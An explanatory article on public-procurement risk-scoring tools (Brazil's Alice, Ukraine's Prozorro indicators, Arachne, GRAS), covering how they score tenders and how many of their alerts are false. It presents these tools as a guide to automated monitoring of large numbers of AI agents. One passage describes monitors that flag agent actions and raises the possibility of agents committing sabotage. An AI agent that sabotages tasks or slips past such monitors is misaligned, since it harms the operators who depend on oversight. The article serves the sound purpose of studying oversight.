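# What procurement risk-scoring systems teach about automated monitoring of many AI agents

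## What are procurement risk-scoring systems, and why compare them with the monitoring of AI agents?

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and building works by public bodies. It amounts to about 13% of GDP in the member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, according to the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026*. Procurement risk-scoring systems are software that searches the records of these purchases for signs of corruption, collusion or error and passes the most suspicious cases to auditors. Most examine tenders, which are public bodies' calls for offers to supply something. An indicator, or red flag, is one measurable sign of possible wrongdoing, such as a single bidder or a very short deadline. A risk score combines indicators into a number that ranks cases for review. An alert is a case that the system passes to a human because it detected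 an indicator or because the score crossed a threshold.

A flag marks a purchase or firm where wrongdoing is more likely than usual, and a person then has to investigate. A tender with one bidder may have a favoured supplier behind it, but the OECD also lists more ordinary causes: few suppliers in the market, a remote location, a badly designed tender, or a buyer that made too little effort to reach firms. The World Bank's *Governance Risk Assessment System (GRAS)* (2023), written by the builders of one such tool, acknowledges that software of this kind "can rarely point at actual cases of fraud, corruption or collusion".

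### From plan to amendment

A purchase begins with planning, when the procuring entity (the public body that runs the tender and signs the contract) decides what it needs, estimates the price and chooses a procedure. A corrupt official can do most of the rigging at this stage, before any competing firm has heard of the purchase. The OECD's examples are informal agreements with a supplier, technical specifications written to fit one company, and unjustified use of non-competitive procedures.

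Next the entity publishes the tender and firms submit offers. Favouritism at this stage can look like poor advertising. If the entity publishes no notice, or publishes one just before the deadline, a firm that already knew about the purchase may be the only bidder. Firms can also cheat through bid rigging, in which companies that should be competing agree who will win and at what price. The World Bank distinguishes this collusion from corruption because bidders can collude without a public official. It uses "fraud" for deception by one party to gain an advantage, such as forging a certificate in a bid. In practice, collusion, corruption and fraud often occur together.

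Officials then evaluate the bids and award the contract. *How to Improve Procurement Monitoring* (Kuts, 2023), a study for Transparency International Ukraine, sets out the offences under Ukrainian law. They include rejecting a bid without proper grounds, failing to reject a bid that breaks the rules, and signing a contract whose terms differ from the tender documents or the winning bid. A bribe can pay for a decision at any stage. The payment doesn't appear in the procurement data, but software can detect the unusual decision that it bought.

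During delivery, a supplier can do poor work, invoice for goods that never arrived, or collude with the official who supervises the job. The parties can also abuse contract amendments, because the competition is over by then and a firm that won with a low price can try to recover the money. StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, worked with Prozorro, the country's electronic procurement system, on two indicators for this stage, which went live in late 2025. One flags contracts with three or more amendments. The other flags contracts in which at least two amendments cite an "improvement of the quality" of the purchase, a catch-all ground in Ukrainian law. Together they produced 4,195 flags in two weeks. One contract, worth nearly UAH 2 billion, was for a border crossing to Romania, and its two "quality" amendments dealt with advance payments, bank details and budget commitments. Someone may have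 cited quality to conceal the changes, or a clerk may have just picked the closest available option.

Simple mistakes happen at every stage, and the rules do not always distinguish them from other problems. Ukrainian auditors look for any departure from procurement law, and Kuts notes that the law does not separate significant violations from insignificant ones, except to some extent through the size of the fine. The statistics count both an official who publishes information late, who faces a fine of UAH 1,700, and the head of an entity that signs contracts without the required procedure, who faces up to UAH 170,000, as violations.

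### The systems in use

These tools are common but not universal. In a 2024 OECD survey of 40 member and partner countries, 14 (35%) had a red-flag system for procurement risks. Sixteen used data analytics to identify or monitor integrity risks in procurement, and only three used AI to do so.

Brazil has one of the best-known procurement risk-scoring systems. The Comptroller General's office (CGU), the federal government's internal auditor, was running a tool called Alice by 2016, when it shared the software with the federal audit court. Alice collects new tender notices every day and sends alerts to more than 500 users, including auditors, prosecutors and state and municipal comptrollers. In 2023 it analysed 190,923 purchases, and its alerts led to 203 audits, or roughly one for every 940 purchases. These are the CGU's own figures, published in *Robot Alice*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue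 of public-sector innovations.

In Ukraine the indicators are built into Prozorro itself. The OECD's *Digital tools to monitor and predict risks*, a promotional account of the project, dates them to 2018, when 35 indicators marked 15% of transactions as risky each week. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development helped the government build them. The current rules are in the Міністерство фінансів України's *Порядок застосування автоматичних індикаторів ризиків* (2024), the finance ministry's procedure for applying the indicators. Under it, the software calculates the indicators in real time and places a ranked list of risky purchases in an online account for auditors at the State Audit Service. An indicator is only one of five grounds for opening a check. The others are tips from public authorities, press reports, complaints from civil society groups and whatever the auditors notice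 in Prozorro themselves.

The European Commission's tool, Arachne, covers EU-funded projects and the contracts within them. Smets's (2024) training slides, *Arachne*, describe 107 indicators in seven groups, which draw on project data from national authorities and on a commercial database of about 450 million companies. Arachne's main users are the national bodies that manage and pay out the funds. Member states can use it for free, but several have declined. Schmit (2022), answering a parliamentary question for the Commission, listed Germany, Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Poland, Greece and Cyprus as non-users for the 2014–2020 funding period. Between April and June 2026, the Commission replaced the tool with Arachne+, which has 78 indicators. According to the European Commission's *What is ARACHNE?*, member states will have to supply data from 2028, but using the scores remains voluntary for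 now.

GRAS, the World Bank's system, is a second Brazilian case. The Bank piloted it in late 2022 with the states of Mato Grosso and Rio de Janeiro and the cities of São Paulo and Porto Alegre, and those governments began using it in January 2023. It holds data on more than 2 million contracts, and the framework behind it has 60 red flags. Alice sends messages to its users, but auditors and investigators mostly search GRAS themselves, filtering suppliers by the flags they care about. This difference may affect how much a system achieves, because a search tool helps only when someone uses it.

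*Red flags in public procurement* (Salazar, 2024), a guide from the Open Contracting Partnership, describes more of these systems. The Dominican Republic's procurement agency monitors all procurement processes in real time with 21 flags, so it both runs the system and is the first to read the results. In Kazakhstan, redflags.ai is run by Datanomix, a private company that has built software for government agencies since 2010. It pools procurement data from several official sources, and procurement officers and senior officials can sign up for automatic alerts. The guide also describes an Italian tool, in use since 2022, that scores the corruption risk of municipalities and regions rather than individual tenders, so the meaning of "risk score" varies somewhat between systems.

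### Four outcomes and a formula

Four rates help describe how often a system that flags suspicious cases is right or wrong. The base rate is the share of all cases that involve wrongdoing. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of those cases that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which review confirms wrongdoing.

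People often confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 6% does not mean that 6% of alerts are wrong. It means that 6% of honest purchases set off an alert, and if nearly all purchases are honest, that can be most of the alerts. The OECD's *Outlook* offers figures to try this on. It cites work by Aldana, Falcón-Cortés and Larralde on 1.54 million Mexican public contracts, in which a machine-learning model identified corrupt contracts with 88% accuracy and clean ones with 94%. Take these as a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 6%, and suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of contracts are corrupt. Then 10,000 contracts come out like this:

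| | Corrupt (200) | Clean (9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 176 true positives | 588 false positives |
| **Not flagged** | 24 false negatives | 9,212 true negatives |

There are 764 alerts and 176 of them are right, a precision of 23%. The same result follows directly from the other three rates:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)]

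Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of contracts were corrupt, the same model's precision would rise to 62%. At 0.2%, it would fall to about 3%, and an auditor would open about 35 files to find one bad contract. So an audit office can't use a vendor's accuracy figures alone, even honest ones, to predict how many of its alerts will be worth investigating. It also needs to know how common wrongdoing is among the cases it scores.

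Nobody knows that number well, partly because of the problem of selective labels. Outcomes are known only for the cases that someone chose to examine, which biases estimates made from them. Ukraine's auditors monitored 12,191 tenders in one recent year and found violations in 8,000, according to an opinion article in the Kyiv Independent. The auditors did not pick these tenders at random, so the result does not mean that two thirds of Ukraine's 3.6 million purchases that year broke the law. The two figures can't show whether the auditors were good at picking bad tenders or whether violations are so common, once late paperwork is counted, that almost any selection would have found nearly as many.

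### Many cases, few reviewers

The first difficulty for auditors is the number of purchases. *Звіт про результати аналізу щорічного звіту* (2026), the Ukrainian Accounting Chamber's review of the economy ministry's annual procurement report, gives a total of 3,513,453 purchases for 2025. Of these, 409,231 went through competitive or negotiated procedures in the electronic system. The State Audit Service monitored nearly 11,000 purchases that year, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Public procurement 2025*. That is about 0.3% of the total, and it would be under 3% even if every monitored purchase had come from the smaller group. Coverage by value was much higher. The monitored purchases were worth an estimated UAH 229.5 billion, compared with UAH 931 billion for all purchases in the ministry's count, so auditors evidently favor large purchases.

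The tight constraint is therefore review capacity, the number of cases that human reviewers can examine in a given time. Ukraine's rules include a procedure for this. When there are more risky purchases on the list than checks in the audit office's budget plan, the finance ministry's procedure lets officials narrow the list further by purchase value, source of funds and a few other criteria.

The records, however, are unusually good. Prozorro publishes each purchase from planning until the contract is carried out, on the principle that "everyone sees everything", and the auditors' correspondence with the procuring entity appears on the same page. The records are not quite complete. Ukrainian buyers need not publish a report on contracts below UAH 50,000 that they sign outside the electronic system, and the Accounting Chamber complains that the ministry left defence purchases out of its count.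 But software can easily read every step of every purchase inside the system, so the auditors are no longer limited by how much they can read.

They are limited by the work of finding out the truth. In a GRAS case from Rio de Janeiro, auditors had a tip about a company with 11 contracts worth more than R$16 million in total. Its main registered business was catering, but it was also registered for motor parts, medical instruments, petrochemicals and ship repair. One shareholder was receiving Bolsa Família, a cash benefit for poor families, which suggests that this person was a front for someone else. The same shareholder had also been a supplier to a local politician's campaign. The other shareholder was a social worker at a federal hospital, and most of the contracts were for supplying food to hospitals. This looks very suspicious, but to prove a crime, investigators would still have to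 establish who really owned the firm and who in the hospitals chose it, and a database cannot do that for them. Courts take even longer. The European Court of Auditors (2026) warned that judges may confirm fraud in the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund only after the fund has closed, when member states no longer report cases.

Whether wrongdoing is rare depends on what one counts. Serious corruption is presumably much less common than the missed deadlines that fill the violation statistics. But the World Bank team points out that in some markets corruption is the norm and honest firms are the outliers. In those markets, an indicator that flags unusual behaviour will flag the honest firms.

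Operators of AI agents face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with limited human direction. It might search files, write and run code, or send messages, and software can log each step. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reads what agents do and flags suspect behaviour. A firm running thousands of agents has a detailed record of their activity, but far more of it than its staff can read. Misconduct is probably uncommon, and the firm has no easy way to tell whether a flagged action was sabotage or a reasonable step that looked odd. These similarities make the comparison worth trying, but they do not show that it holds. The people in the procurement record are officials and contractors who know the rules, remember the last audit and can go to prison, and we need evidence to determine whether their behaviour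 under scrutiny is any guide to that of AI agents.

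## How does a tender become a risk score?

A scoring system collects the records of a purchase, checks them for indicators, combines the results, picks out the worst cases and sends them to an auditor. An error at one step carries through to the end. If a clerk mistypes a firm's registration number, the software can't find the firm's owners, the ownership indicator doesn't trigger, and the auditor sees a reassuringly low score.

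### Collecting the data

The software takes data from notices, tender documents, bids and contracts, and often from company registers, and creates a record for each purchase. The record has fields such as the deadline, the number of bidders and the winner.

This is easiest in Ukraine, where the indicators run inside the purchasing system, Prozorro. Under the finance ministry's 2024 methodology, the software may also use state registers and any database open to the State Audit Service. In practice it mostly uses Prozorro's own data, according to *Удосконалення методики контролю державних закупівель* (2025), a conference paper by Ostroverkhov, an economist at West Ukrainian National University. Ostroverkhov wants much closer links to outside registers, because the software needs them to find tax debts, hidden owners and ties between bidders.

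The auditors who built Alice had to get data from outside the CGU, as Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira (2022) describe in *Alice*. The CGU started in 2014 with a tender database that was up to a month old and lacked the text of the notices. The text was public on the federal purchasing portal, but behind a captcha, a puzzle meant to block automated downloads. The state company that ran the portal would have charged for direct access and put the request in a queue. So the team paid people to solve the captchas, at about 50 US cents per thousand, and one of the auditors paid the bill personally. This gave them 442,557 files from 140,888 tenders to test the software on. By 2022 Alice was collecting data every day from two purchasing platforms, the official gazette, and the spending databases of São Paulo state and its municipalities.

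The European Commission's *Guidance Note on the Use of Arachne* (2022) recommends that national authorities upload their project data at least every quarter. The commercial company data also came in quarterly at the time, so a firm that changed hands in January could still appear under its old owner until spring.

Systems that look for ownership links must also work out whether two records describe the same person or firm. Arachne first strips company and personal names down to their basic words and looks for an exact match. If it finds none, it accepts a near match, such as a name with a typing error, and is more lenient when the birth dates are the same. It never matches people whose recorded birth dates differ. This prevents some confusion between people with the same name, but one wrong digit in a birth date can hide a real link.

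GRAS needs the most data. Its framework uses eight categories, including employment records, election data, blacklists and criminal records. All 60 flags need procurement data, but the World Bank team estimates that only about a third could run on that alone. Thirty-nine flags use company and shareholder records. The Brazilian version has every category except officials' declarations of assets and interests.

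### Turning data into indicators

The simplest indicator is a fixed rule, such as "three or more contract amendments". All of Prozorro's indicators are rules with preset parameters. Some apply to one purchase and others to several purchases over a period. Events in the system switch them on and off as the purchase moves from notice to contract. The State Audit Service, whose staff receive the results, helped design the monitoring method, according to the OECD.

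A risk indicator can work as written and still not help an auditor decide which contract to read first. StateWatch examined 26 contracts, worth UAH 23.36 billion in total, signed by Ukraine's State Logistics Operator, which buys fuel and food for the armed forces. Every contract had at least two "quality" amendments, so the indicator for such amendments would flag all 26. Most of these amendments were actually administrative corrections.

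Alice began as a text search. In 2014 the CGU's office in Mato Grosso circulated a list of 21 common ways tender notices restrict competition, for auditors to look for when reading them. The developers wanted to spare auditors that reading, so their software finds keywords and then analyses the words around them to reduce false alarms. For instance, the phrase "site visit" could appear in a notice that makes a visit compulsory, which may deter distant firms, or in one that says no visit is necessary. The team tested checks for 13 of the 21 problems, measured how often each was right, and shelved the least accurate ones.

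By 2022 Alice had 40 checks, which Brazilian auditors call "trails". Some search the documents and can run as soon as the buyer publishes them. Others compare the purchase with outside registers (Alice draws on 23 databases in all). Checks on a company need its name, so in a competitive tender they have to wait until firms have bid or the buyer has announced the result. In a direct purchase, the buyer has usually picked the supplier by the time the notice appears, so the software can check the firm immediately.

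Arachne and GRAS are built around such links. Arachne looks for connections between the recipients of EU money, their contractors and their subcontractors, and checks the people behind them against lists of politicians, senior officials and sanctioned persons. It also flags addresses where many companies are registered, which can be a sign of letterbox firms. GRAS sorts its flags into 23 risk patterns and four groups:

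| Group | Patterns | Flags | Example of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement cycle | 3 | 8 | The firm wins a large share of its contracts as the only bidder |
| Collusion | 8 | 24 | The firm keeps bidding but hardly ever wins |
| Supplier characteristics | 9 | 18 | The firm won its first contract soon after it was founded |
| Political connections | 3 | 10 | The firm donated to a politician and then won contracts |

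Most of these flags describe a supplier, so a tender with a single bidder matters mainly as part of the winner's history. Twenty uncontested wins by the same firm are harder to attribute to bad luck than one.

Many of the flags also need a cut-off, and choosing one is partly guesswork. The World Bank team says there is no agreed point at which a cost overrun becomes suspicious, though earlier research on Bank-funded projects used 20%. In the US federal market, researchers found that political donations had a discernible effect on contracting risks only above about $11,000, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold in a Brazilian town.

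### Letting a language model read the documents

Keyword searches fail when someone writes the same requirement in an unexpected way, and they are bad at comparing prices because buyers describe the same product in dozens of ways. Alice 360, a newer system at Brazil's federal audit court, uses large language models for this. Version 1, from 2021 to 2023, relied on fixed text patterns.

*ALICE360*, by Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues, describes software that takes new purchases from the national procurement portal each night and converts scanned pages into text. A language model extracts the description of each item from the PDF. The system then stores the description as a vector, a list of numbers that places items with similar meanings close together. To check a price, it searches past purchases for similar items, and a language model rejects those that aren't comparable, such as the same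 drug in a different dose. A statistical test then determines whether the price is unusually high. The auditor gets the result and the purchases used in the comparison, or the word "inconclusive" if there were fewer than three such purchases.

In internal tests, the model extracted descriptions correctly about 98% of the time. In a pilot on what the team calls a limited sample, the system retrieved comparable items with a precision of 94.1%. That figure is only weak evidence of how many overpricing alerts were right.

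The Brazilian Federal Court of Accounts' *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a slide presentation from November, gives a lower figure for the same part of the process. The step that turns documents into text succeeded 70–75% of the time, even with a second, more expensive model for difficult PDFs. Poor scans were one of the problems. The 98% may refer only to documents that the software could read, in which case the two figures are compatible. The slides call 70–75% a "sweet spot", although it means that at least a quarter of the documents failed. The eight organisations in the pilot did not yet have full document extraction for all items, and the analysis still used only the portal's metadata, the short structured fields that buyers fill in.

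The claims about scale also need care. Mendonça and colleagues say the platform can prioritise about R$133 billion of risky purchases out of R$591 billion published between July 2023 and July 2024. The slides give R$107 billion out of R$477 billion for the same period. Although the totals differ by more than R$100 billion, the risky share is about 22.5% in both. The risky amounts were probably calculated as a fixed percentage of each total, not by adding up the purchases the system had flagged.

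Version 2 divides the work among three language-model agents. One creates categories of goods and decides which features matter for the price, another compares items, and a third reviews the categories each week and proposes changes. A human must approve changes to the categories. If the software put two different drugs in one category, every later price comparison between them would be wrong.

### Combining the indicators

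The system needs a way to compare a tender that has set off several indicators with one that has set off different ones.

Ukraine has tried two methods of scoring tenders. Under the finance ministry's 2020 methodology, each indicator had a weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and the software added up the weights of the indicators that a tender triggered. When officials set the weights, they took into account whether the law punished the suspected violation. Five trivial indicators could therefore count as much as one serious one.

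In September 2024 the ministry abandoned the weights. Each indicator now has a high, medium or low priority, and the software counts how many have fired. The ministry's procedure tells auditors to consider purchases in this order:

1. four or more flags, at least one of them high priority
2. three flags, at least one high
3. two flags, at least one high
4. one high-priority flag
5. two or more flags, all medium or low

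So a single serious flag now outranks any number of lesser ones. A week after issuing the rules, the ministry amended the first step to add the words "at least one". The five steps still don't cover a purchase with only one medium or low flag. Ostroverkhov nevertheless complained in late 2025 that most indicators had equal influence on the decision to open a check, and proposed weights based on the money at stake.

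Arachne's 2022 formulas used averages to give each project a score from 0 to 50 in each of seven categories. For procurement, the software added the three highest indicator scores, divided the sum by 30 and multiplied by 50, so indicators of 10, 8 and 6 produced a score of 40. Four other categories used the five highest indicators and divided their sum by the maximum those five could have scored, or by 30 if that maximum was lower. The minimum divisor of 30 prevented a single indicator from producing an alarming result. If the software had data for only one indicator, and it stood at 10 out of 10, the category score was about 17. But the minimum also meant that missing data could make a project look safer.

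The overall score was the average of the seven categories, so low scores in most categories could hide a high score in one. In the Commission's example, a project scored 23 overall, which looks low, but 48 for concentration, which covers firms that turn up in many funded projects. If the software had calculated all seven categories, the other six averaged about 19. The guidance therefore told authorities to look at individual indicators as well. These formulas are from the old system, though Arachne+ also applies predefined rules.

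Researchers often prefer a composite index that they can compute for any country. The best known is the Corruption Risk Index, which Mihály Fazekas, who also worked on GRAS, developed with several colleagues. Abdou, Basdevant and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities to Corruption in Public Procurement and Their Price Impact*, a paper that Fazekas co-wrote, use a version with seven flags:

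CRI = (single bidder + non-open procedure + no published call + risky bidding period + risky decision period + spending concentration + supplier in a secrecy jurisdiction) ÷ 7

Each flag gets 0 for low risk, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. A very short bidding period can keep out competitors, and a very long one can mean that the buyer kept changing the terms, so both can count as risky. Averaged across flags, Romania's contracts scored 0.11 and Uganda's 0.54. Uganda's score uses six flags because there were no data on secrecy jurisdictions.

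The researchers had no list of proven corruption cases to test the index against. They drew the line between risky and normal values largely according to which values were associated with single bidding. This makes sense because corrupt deals usually require someone to keep competitors out, but competition can be weak for other reasons. They also compared the index with prices. In Romania, each additional flag was associated with a price 4.4 percentage points higher relative to the buyer's estimate, while in Indonesia the difference was 1 point.

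Equal weights make the index worse at predicting prices. In Georgia, a statistical model with the full index explained 21% of the variation in relative prices, while a model with the same controls but only single bidding in place of the index explained 40%. Contracts without a published call were slightly cheaper than others, yet that flag counts as much as any other. Abdou and colleagues accept that weights fitted to the data would predict prices better, but they kept the simple average because it is easy to interpret and treats every country alike. That is a good argument when comparing countries, but a weaker one when an audit office has to choose which cases to examine.

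A model trained on past cases gets its weights from the data. Developers collect purchases that auditors or courts have already judged, record the indicators for each, and let an algorithm find the weights that best separate the bad cases from the clean ones. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model starts from a baseline number, adds a weight for every indicator that is present, and converts the total *z* into a probability:

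probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

More complex models can also learn that two indicators together signal more risk than either does alone. But every trained model learns from the selective labels described earlier. If auditors rarely investigated who owned the winning firms, few confirmed cases will include ownership links, and the model will learn that such links hardly matter.

### One tender, three scores

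Suppose a town invites bids to supply school meals and gives firms only a few days to respond. Only one company bids, and it wins. The company is new, but its owner also owns the firm that supplied the town's school meals for the previous six years.

The auditors have limited time, and there are two other purchases they could review. In a road repair tender, the buyer rejected two of the three bids and chose the third. A university bought a microscope from its only manufacturer through a negotiated procedure, without publishing a call for bids.

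In this example, the rule list follows Ukraine's five steps, but the priorities are invented. A negotiated procedure and the rejection of every bidder but the winner are high priority, a single bidder is medium, and a short deadline is low. The list has no indicator for ownership links. The school meals tender has two flags but neither is high priority, so it goes to the fifth step. The road repair tender has one high-priority flag and goes to the fourth. The microscope tender has one high-priority flag and one medium, so it goes to the third step, ahead of the other two.

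On the Corruption Risk Index, the school meals tender gets 1 for the single bidder, 1 for the short bidding period and, say, 0.5 for the quick decision. It gets 0 for concentration because the winner is new and has no large share of the town's spending. The winner's short history should worry an auditor, but it lowers the score. The road repair gets 0.5 each for the decision period and concentration, and nothing for the rejected bids, which are not in the index. The microscope gets 1 each for the single bidder, the procedure and the missing call, and 0.5 for concentration. Its total is divided by six because it had no bidding period.

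Suppose the trained model's baseline is −4, which alone gives a probability of about 2%. A single bidder adds 1, a short deadline 0.5, a non-open procedure 0.3, rejected rivals 1.2 and an ownership link to an earlier supplier 2.5. The school meals tender has a single bidder, a short deadline and an ownership link, so its total is −4 + 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 0, a probability of 50%.

| | School meals | Road repair | Microscope | Rank of school meals |
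|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule list** | Fifth step | Fourth step | Third step | Last |
| **Composite index** | 2.5 ÷ 7 = 0.36 | 1 ÷ 7 = 0.14 | 3.5 ÷ 6 = 0.58 | Second |
| **Trained model** | 50% | 5.7% | 6.3% | First |

The microscope ranks first on two of the lists, although it may well be the least likely of the three purchases to involve wrongdoing. Universities often need equipment that only one company makes.

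Small design choices cause these differences. If the rule list had a high-priority indicator for ownership links, the school meals tender would have three flags, one of them high, and would move from last place to first. If the training data had included no confirmed case with an ownership link, the trained model's weight for that indicator might be zero, and the probability for the school meals tender would drop from 50% to about 8%. An auditor who sees only the final ranking can't tell that such choices have changed it.

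### From a score to an auditor

A system can use a threshold, which sends auditors every case above a certain score, or a ranking, which lets them start at the top and stop when they run out of time. Most systems mix the two. Alice sends alerts for all the problems it finds, but it opens an audit automatically only if the purchase also meets set criteria for value, importance and risk. In 2021 it analysed 35,461 purchases by bodies within the CGU's remit and produced 4,528 alerts, including any false ones, or about 13 for every 100 purchases.

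Alice 360 lets each audit body set its own minimum value. The audit court's slides compare a threshold of R$10,000, which covers more purchases but requires higher model fees and more staff time, with one of R$1 million, which produces fewer and larger cases. A low threshold only makes sense if someone has time to read the additional alerts.

Systems also differ in how they deliver warnings. In Ukraine, the head of the audit office, a deputy or another authorised official decides which purchases on the online list to check. The software records when an event triggered an indicator and when the purchase reached the list, so the delay can be measured later. If an indicator misfires, the auditors must write to Prozorro's administrator to ask for a correction.

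Alice e-mails its results to users every day. Of its 447 users in 2022, 39% were CGU auditors, and the rest worked in the internal audit units of other public bodies. The purchasing body also gets the results, so its officials can correct mistakes without waiting for an audit, though dishonest officials may also learn what the software flags.

Arachne's users could click on a score to see the indicators and data behind it. The Commission advised them to check any "key" indicator with a high score, such as a link between a beneficiary and a contractor, and to examine a project closely if four or more secondary indicators were red. GRAS has no preset ranking, so an experienced auditor can search for a scheme that is common locally. But the World Bank team warns that poorly trained staff can quickly reach attractive but wrong conclusions.

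### Before the award or after it

When the town publishes its tender for school meals, the only flag is the short deadline. The invented model gives the tender a probability of 3%, and the Ukrainian procedure has no step for a single low-priority flag. When bidding closes and only one company has bid, the probability rises to 8%. It reaches 50% only when someone checks the bidder's owners. If that happens after the town has signed the contract, the best evidence comes too late to prevent the deal.

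The Corruption Risk Index has the same problem. On the day of publication, an analyst can check only the flags for the type of procedure, whether there was a call for tenders, and how long firms have to bid. The number of bidders is known once bidding closes. The other three flags, which cover the decision period, the supplier's share of the buyer's spending and the supplier's place of registration, can't be checked until the buyer has chosen a supplier.

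There is still a strong case for early scoring, because problems are much easier to fix before the contract is signed. Rocha and colleagues recall that the CGU used to audit most tenders during the contract or after it had ended. By then the government might have to recover money through administrative and disciplinary proceedings or in court, all of which are slow and take auditors away from other work. Alice's automatic audits last eight calendar days from when the notice is published, so that the buyer can often change the terms before bidding starts. In 2021 the CGU also agreed with the economy ministry to connect Alice to the federal purchasing platform and warn officials while they are still planning a purchase.

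Ukraine's monitoring takes up to 15 working days and can begin at any time from the tender to the end of the contract. Kuts compares this with other state audits, which may come a year or more after the violation. The buyer's officials avoid a fine if they correct a violation found through monitoring, so they have a reason to cooperate while a correction is still possible.

Under the Ukrainian rules, auditors should prefer the most recently published purchases. But the rules also rank purchases by number of flags, and a purchase usually has more opportunities to collect flags as it proceeds. A tender published yesterday may have one flag, while an old contract with several amendments has four. The procedure does not specify how to weigh recency against the number of flags.

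A useful time to check is after firms have bid and before the buyer signs, when the bidders' names are known and the buyer can still ask questions or refuse to go ahead. The old Arachne had a module that let authorities upload the names of applicants and check their connections before choosing one. The Commission stressed that authorities could still sign despite a high score. If the town had run such a check on its only bidder, it would have found the link to the previous caterer in time to ask why the owner needed a new company.

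## How many of the alarms are false?

Suppose a government scores 100,000 tenders in a year and 2% of them are corrupt. Its software flags 70% of the corrupt tenders (1,400 of 2,000) and 10% of the clean ones (9,800 of 98,000). Auditors receive 11,200 alerts, and 87.5% of them are false.

As in the earlier Mexican example, the low base rate causes most of this. Here is the same software with different shares of corrupt tenders:

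| Corrupt tenders | Right alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70 | 9,990 | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 350 | 9,950 | 3.4% |
| 2% | 1,400 | 9,800 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 7,000 | 9,000 | 43.8% |
| 20% | 14,000 | 8,000 | 63.6% |

The number of false alerts barely moves in the first three rows, because nearly all the tenders are clean in each of them.

The calculation is easier with odds. Before any alert, the odds that a tender is corrupt are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, called the likelihood ratio, is 7. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the odds after an alert, which are 7 to 49, or 1 to 7. Perfect detection would raise the ratio only to 10, and precision to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise the ratio to 70, and precision to 59%. Developers who want to waste less of the auditors' time should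 therefore reduce false alarms first, although stricter rules usually let more wrongdoing through.

### Seventeen alerts in Brazil

Counts of false alarms are scarce. The most detailed one for Alice is small. In *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, Dantas and Martins (2022) reviewed the alerts that CGU auditors had examined in 2021 for three state-owned technology firms. Both were CGU auditors, and Martins ran the division that audits these firms. They already suspected that Alice produced many wrong alerts, because auditors saw them in their daily work.

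They found 17 alerts and counted four as founded. The other 13, or 76.4%, were unfounded.

| Firm | Alerts | Founded | Subject of the founded alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serpro (federal data processing) | 12 | 2 | Laptops; a modular data centre |
| Dataprev (social security IT) | 3 | 2 | Software support; desktops and laptops |
| Telebras (telecoms) | 2 | 0 | None |

All four well-founded alerts were about computing. Six of the 13 false ones were about the maintenance of generators, lifts or backup power supplies, and others concerned LED lamps, meal vouchers and insurance for a satellite in orbit. One of Alice's checks may have misread a standard clause in maintenance tenders. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because Dantas and Martins kept the checks secret to prevent people from using the study to evade them.

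The 76.4% figure has at least two weaknesses. The CGU had not finished reviewing one of the four "founded" cases, Dataprev's purchase of desktops and laptops, when Dantas and Martins collected their data in March 2022. One Serpro tender, for backup power in Florianópolis, appears twice in the list, either because Alice sent two alerts or someone copied a row by mistake. Without the unfinished case and the repeat, three of 15 tenders (20%) had a confirmed problem.

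The sample size matters more than either of these. Even if the 17 alerts were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of alerts that were correct would run from about 10% to 47%. They were not a random sample, because Dantas and Martins chose these three firms for their easily available data and to meet a course deadline.

The firms also follow unusual procurement rules, which probably produced extra false alarms. State-owned companies in Brazil buy under their own statute, Law 13.303 of 2016, while ministries follow the general procurement laws. Alice's checks were based on the general laws, so they could flag clauses that are legal for a state company but not for a ministry. Dantas and Martins recommend separate checks for such firms. A ministry may well have a lower false-alarm rate.

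There is also reason to expect a worse figure for Alice as a whole. The 17 alerts came from the CGU's audit management system, where Alice automatically opens tasks only for alerts it classes as critical. If the weaker alerts went out by e-mail and nobody recorded them, the study covers only the stronger ones. Either way, the three-quarters figure can't represent all of Alice's alerts.

Each alert usually takes one auditor up to seven working days. The 13 unfounded alerts could have taken 91 working days, and the CGU spent up to 30 days of work for each alert that it counted as founded. Spending seven full days on each of the 4,528 alerts from 2021 would take one auditor about 144 years. The CGU has some 1,157 people working on audits, according to *ALICE*, a later account by CGU staff (Borges, Belga and colleagues, 2025). The alerts would therefore occupy about an eighth of them for a year.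 This is an upper limit, since seven days is the maximum and an auditor can handle several alerts at once.

A tool can be useful even if a high share of its alarms are false. Dantas and Martins call Alice efficient because the savings the CGU recorded far exceeded the auditors' pay. Before Alice, auditors looked for risky tenders in the official gazette or waited for a complaint, and there is no count of how often those searches came to nothing.

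### From alerts to audits

In 2020 Alice sent 1,276 alerts, and the CGU opened 77 preventive audits based on them, or 6%. The other 94% were not necessarily false. An auditor may drop an alert because the purchase is small, bidding is about to close, or a phone call to the buyer solves the problem. Souto (2024), in a thesis that reviews research on Alice, quotes the CGU's developers as finding a recorded analysis for only 646 of the 4,528 alerts from 2021, though they note that officials may have fixed some of the remaining problems without recording it.

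The alerts that remain after this sorting are usually right. In 2019 the CGU intervened in 41 tenders, and the buyers cancelled nine, suspended 15 and adjusted 11, which together make up 85% of the cases. Souto cites a similar set of 38 tenders from December 2018 to November 2019. Auditors found irregularities in all but five of them.

So one could say that about a quarter of Alice's alerts are correct, or about 85%. The two counts cover different years and buyers, but they differ mainly because a person had already thrown out the weak alerts before the second count. Anyone who quotes a precision figure for such a system should say whether it covers the software alone or the software plus a human filter.

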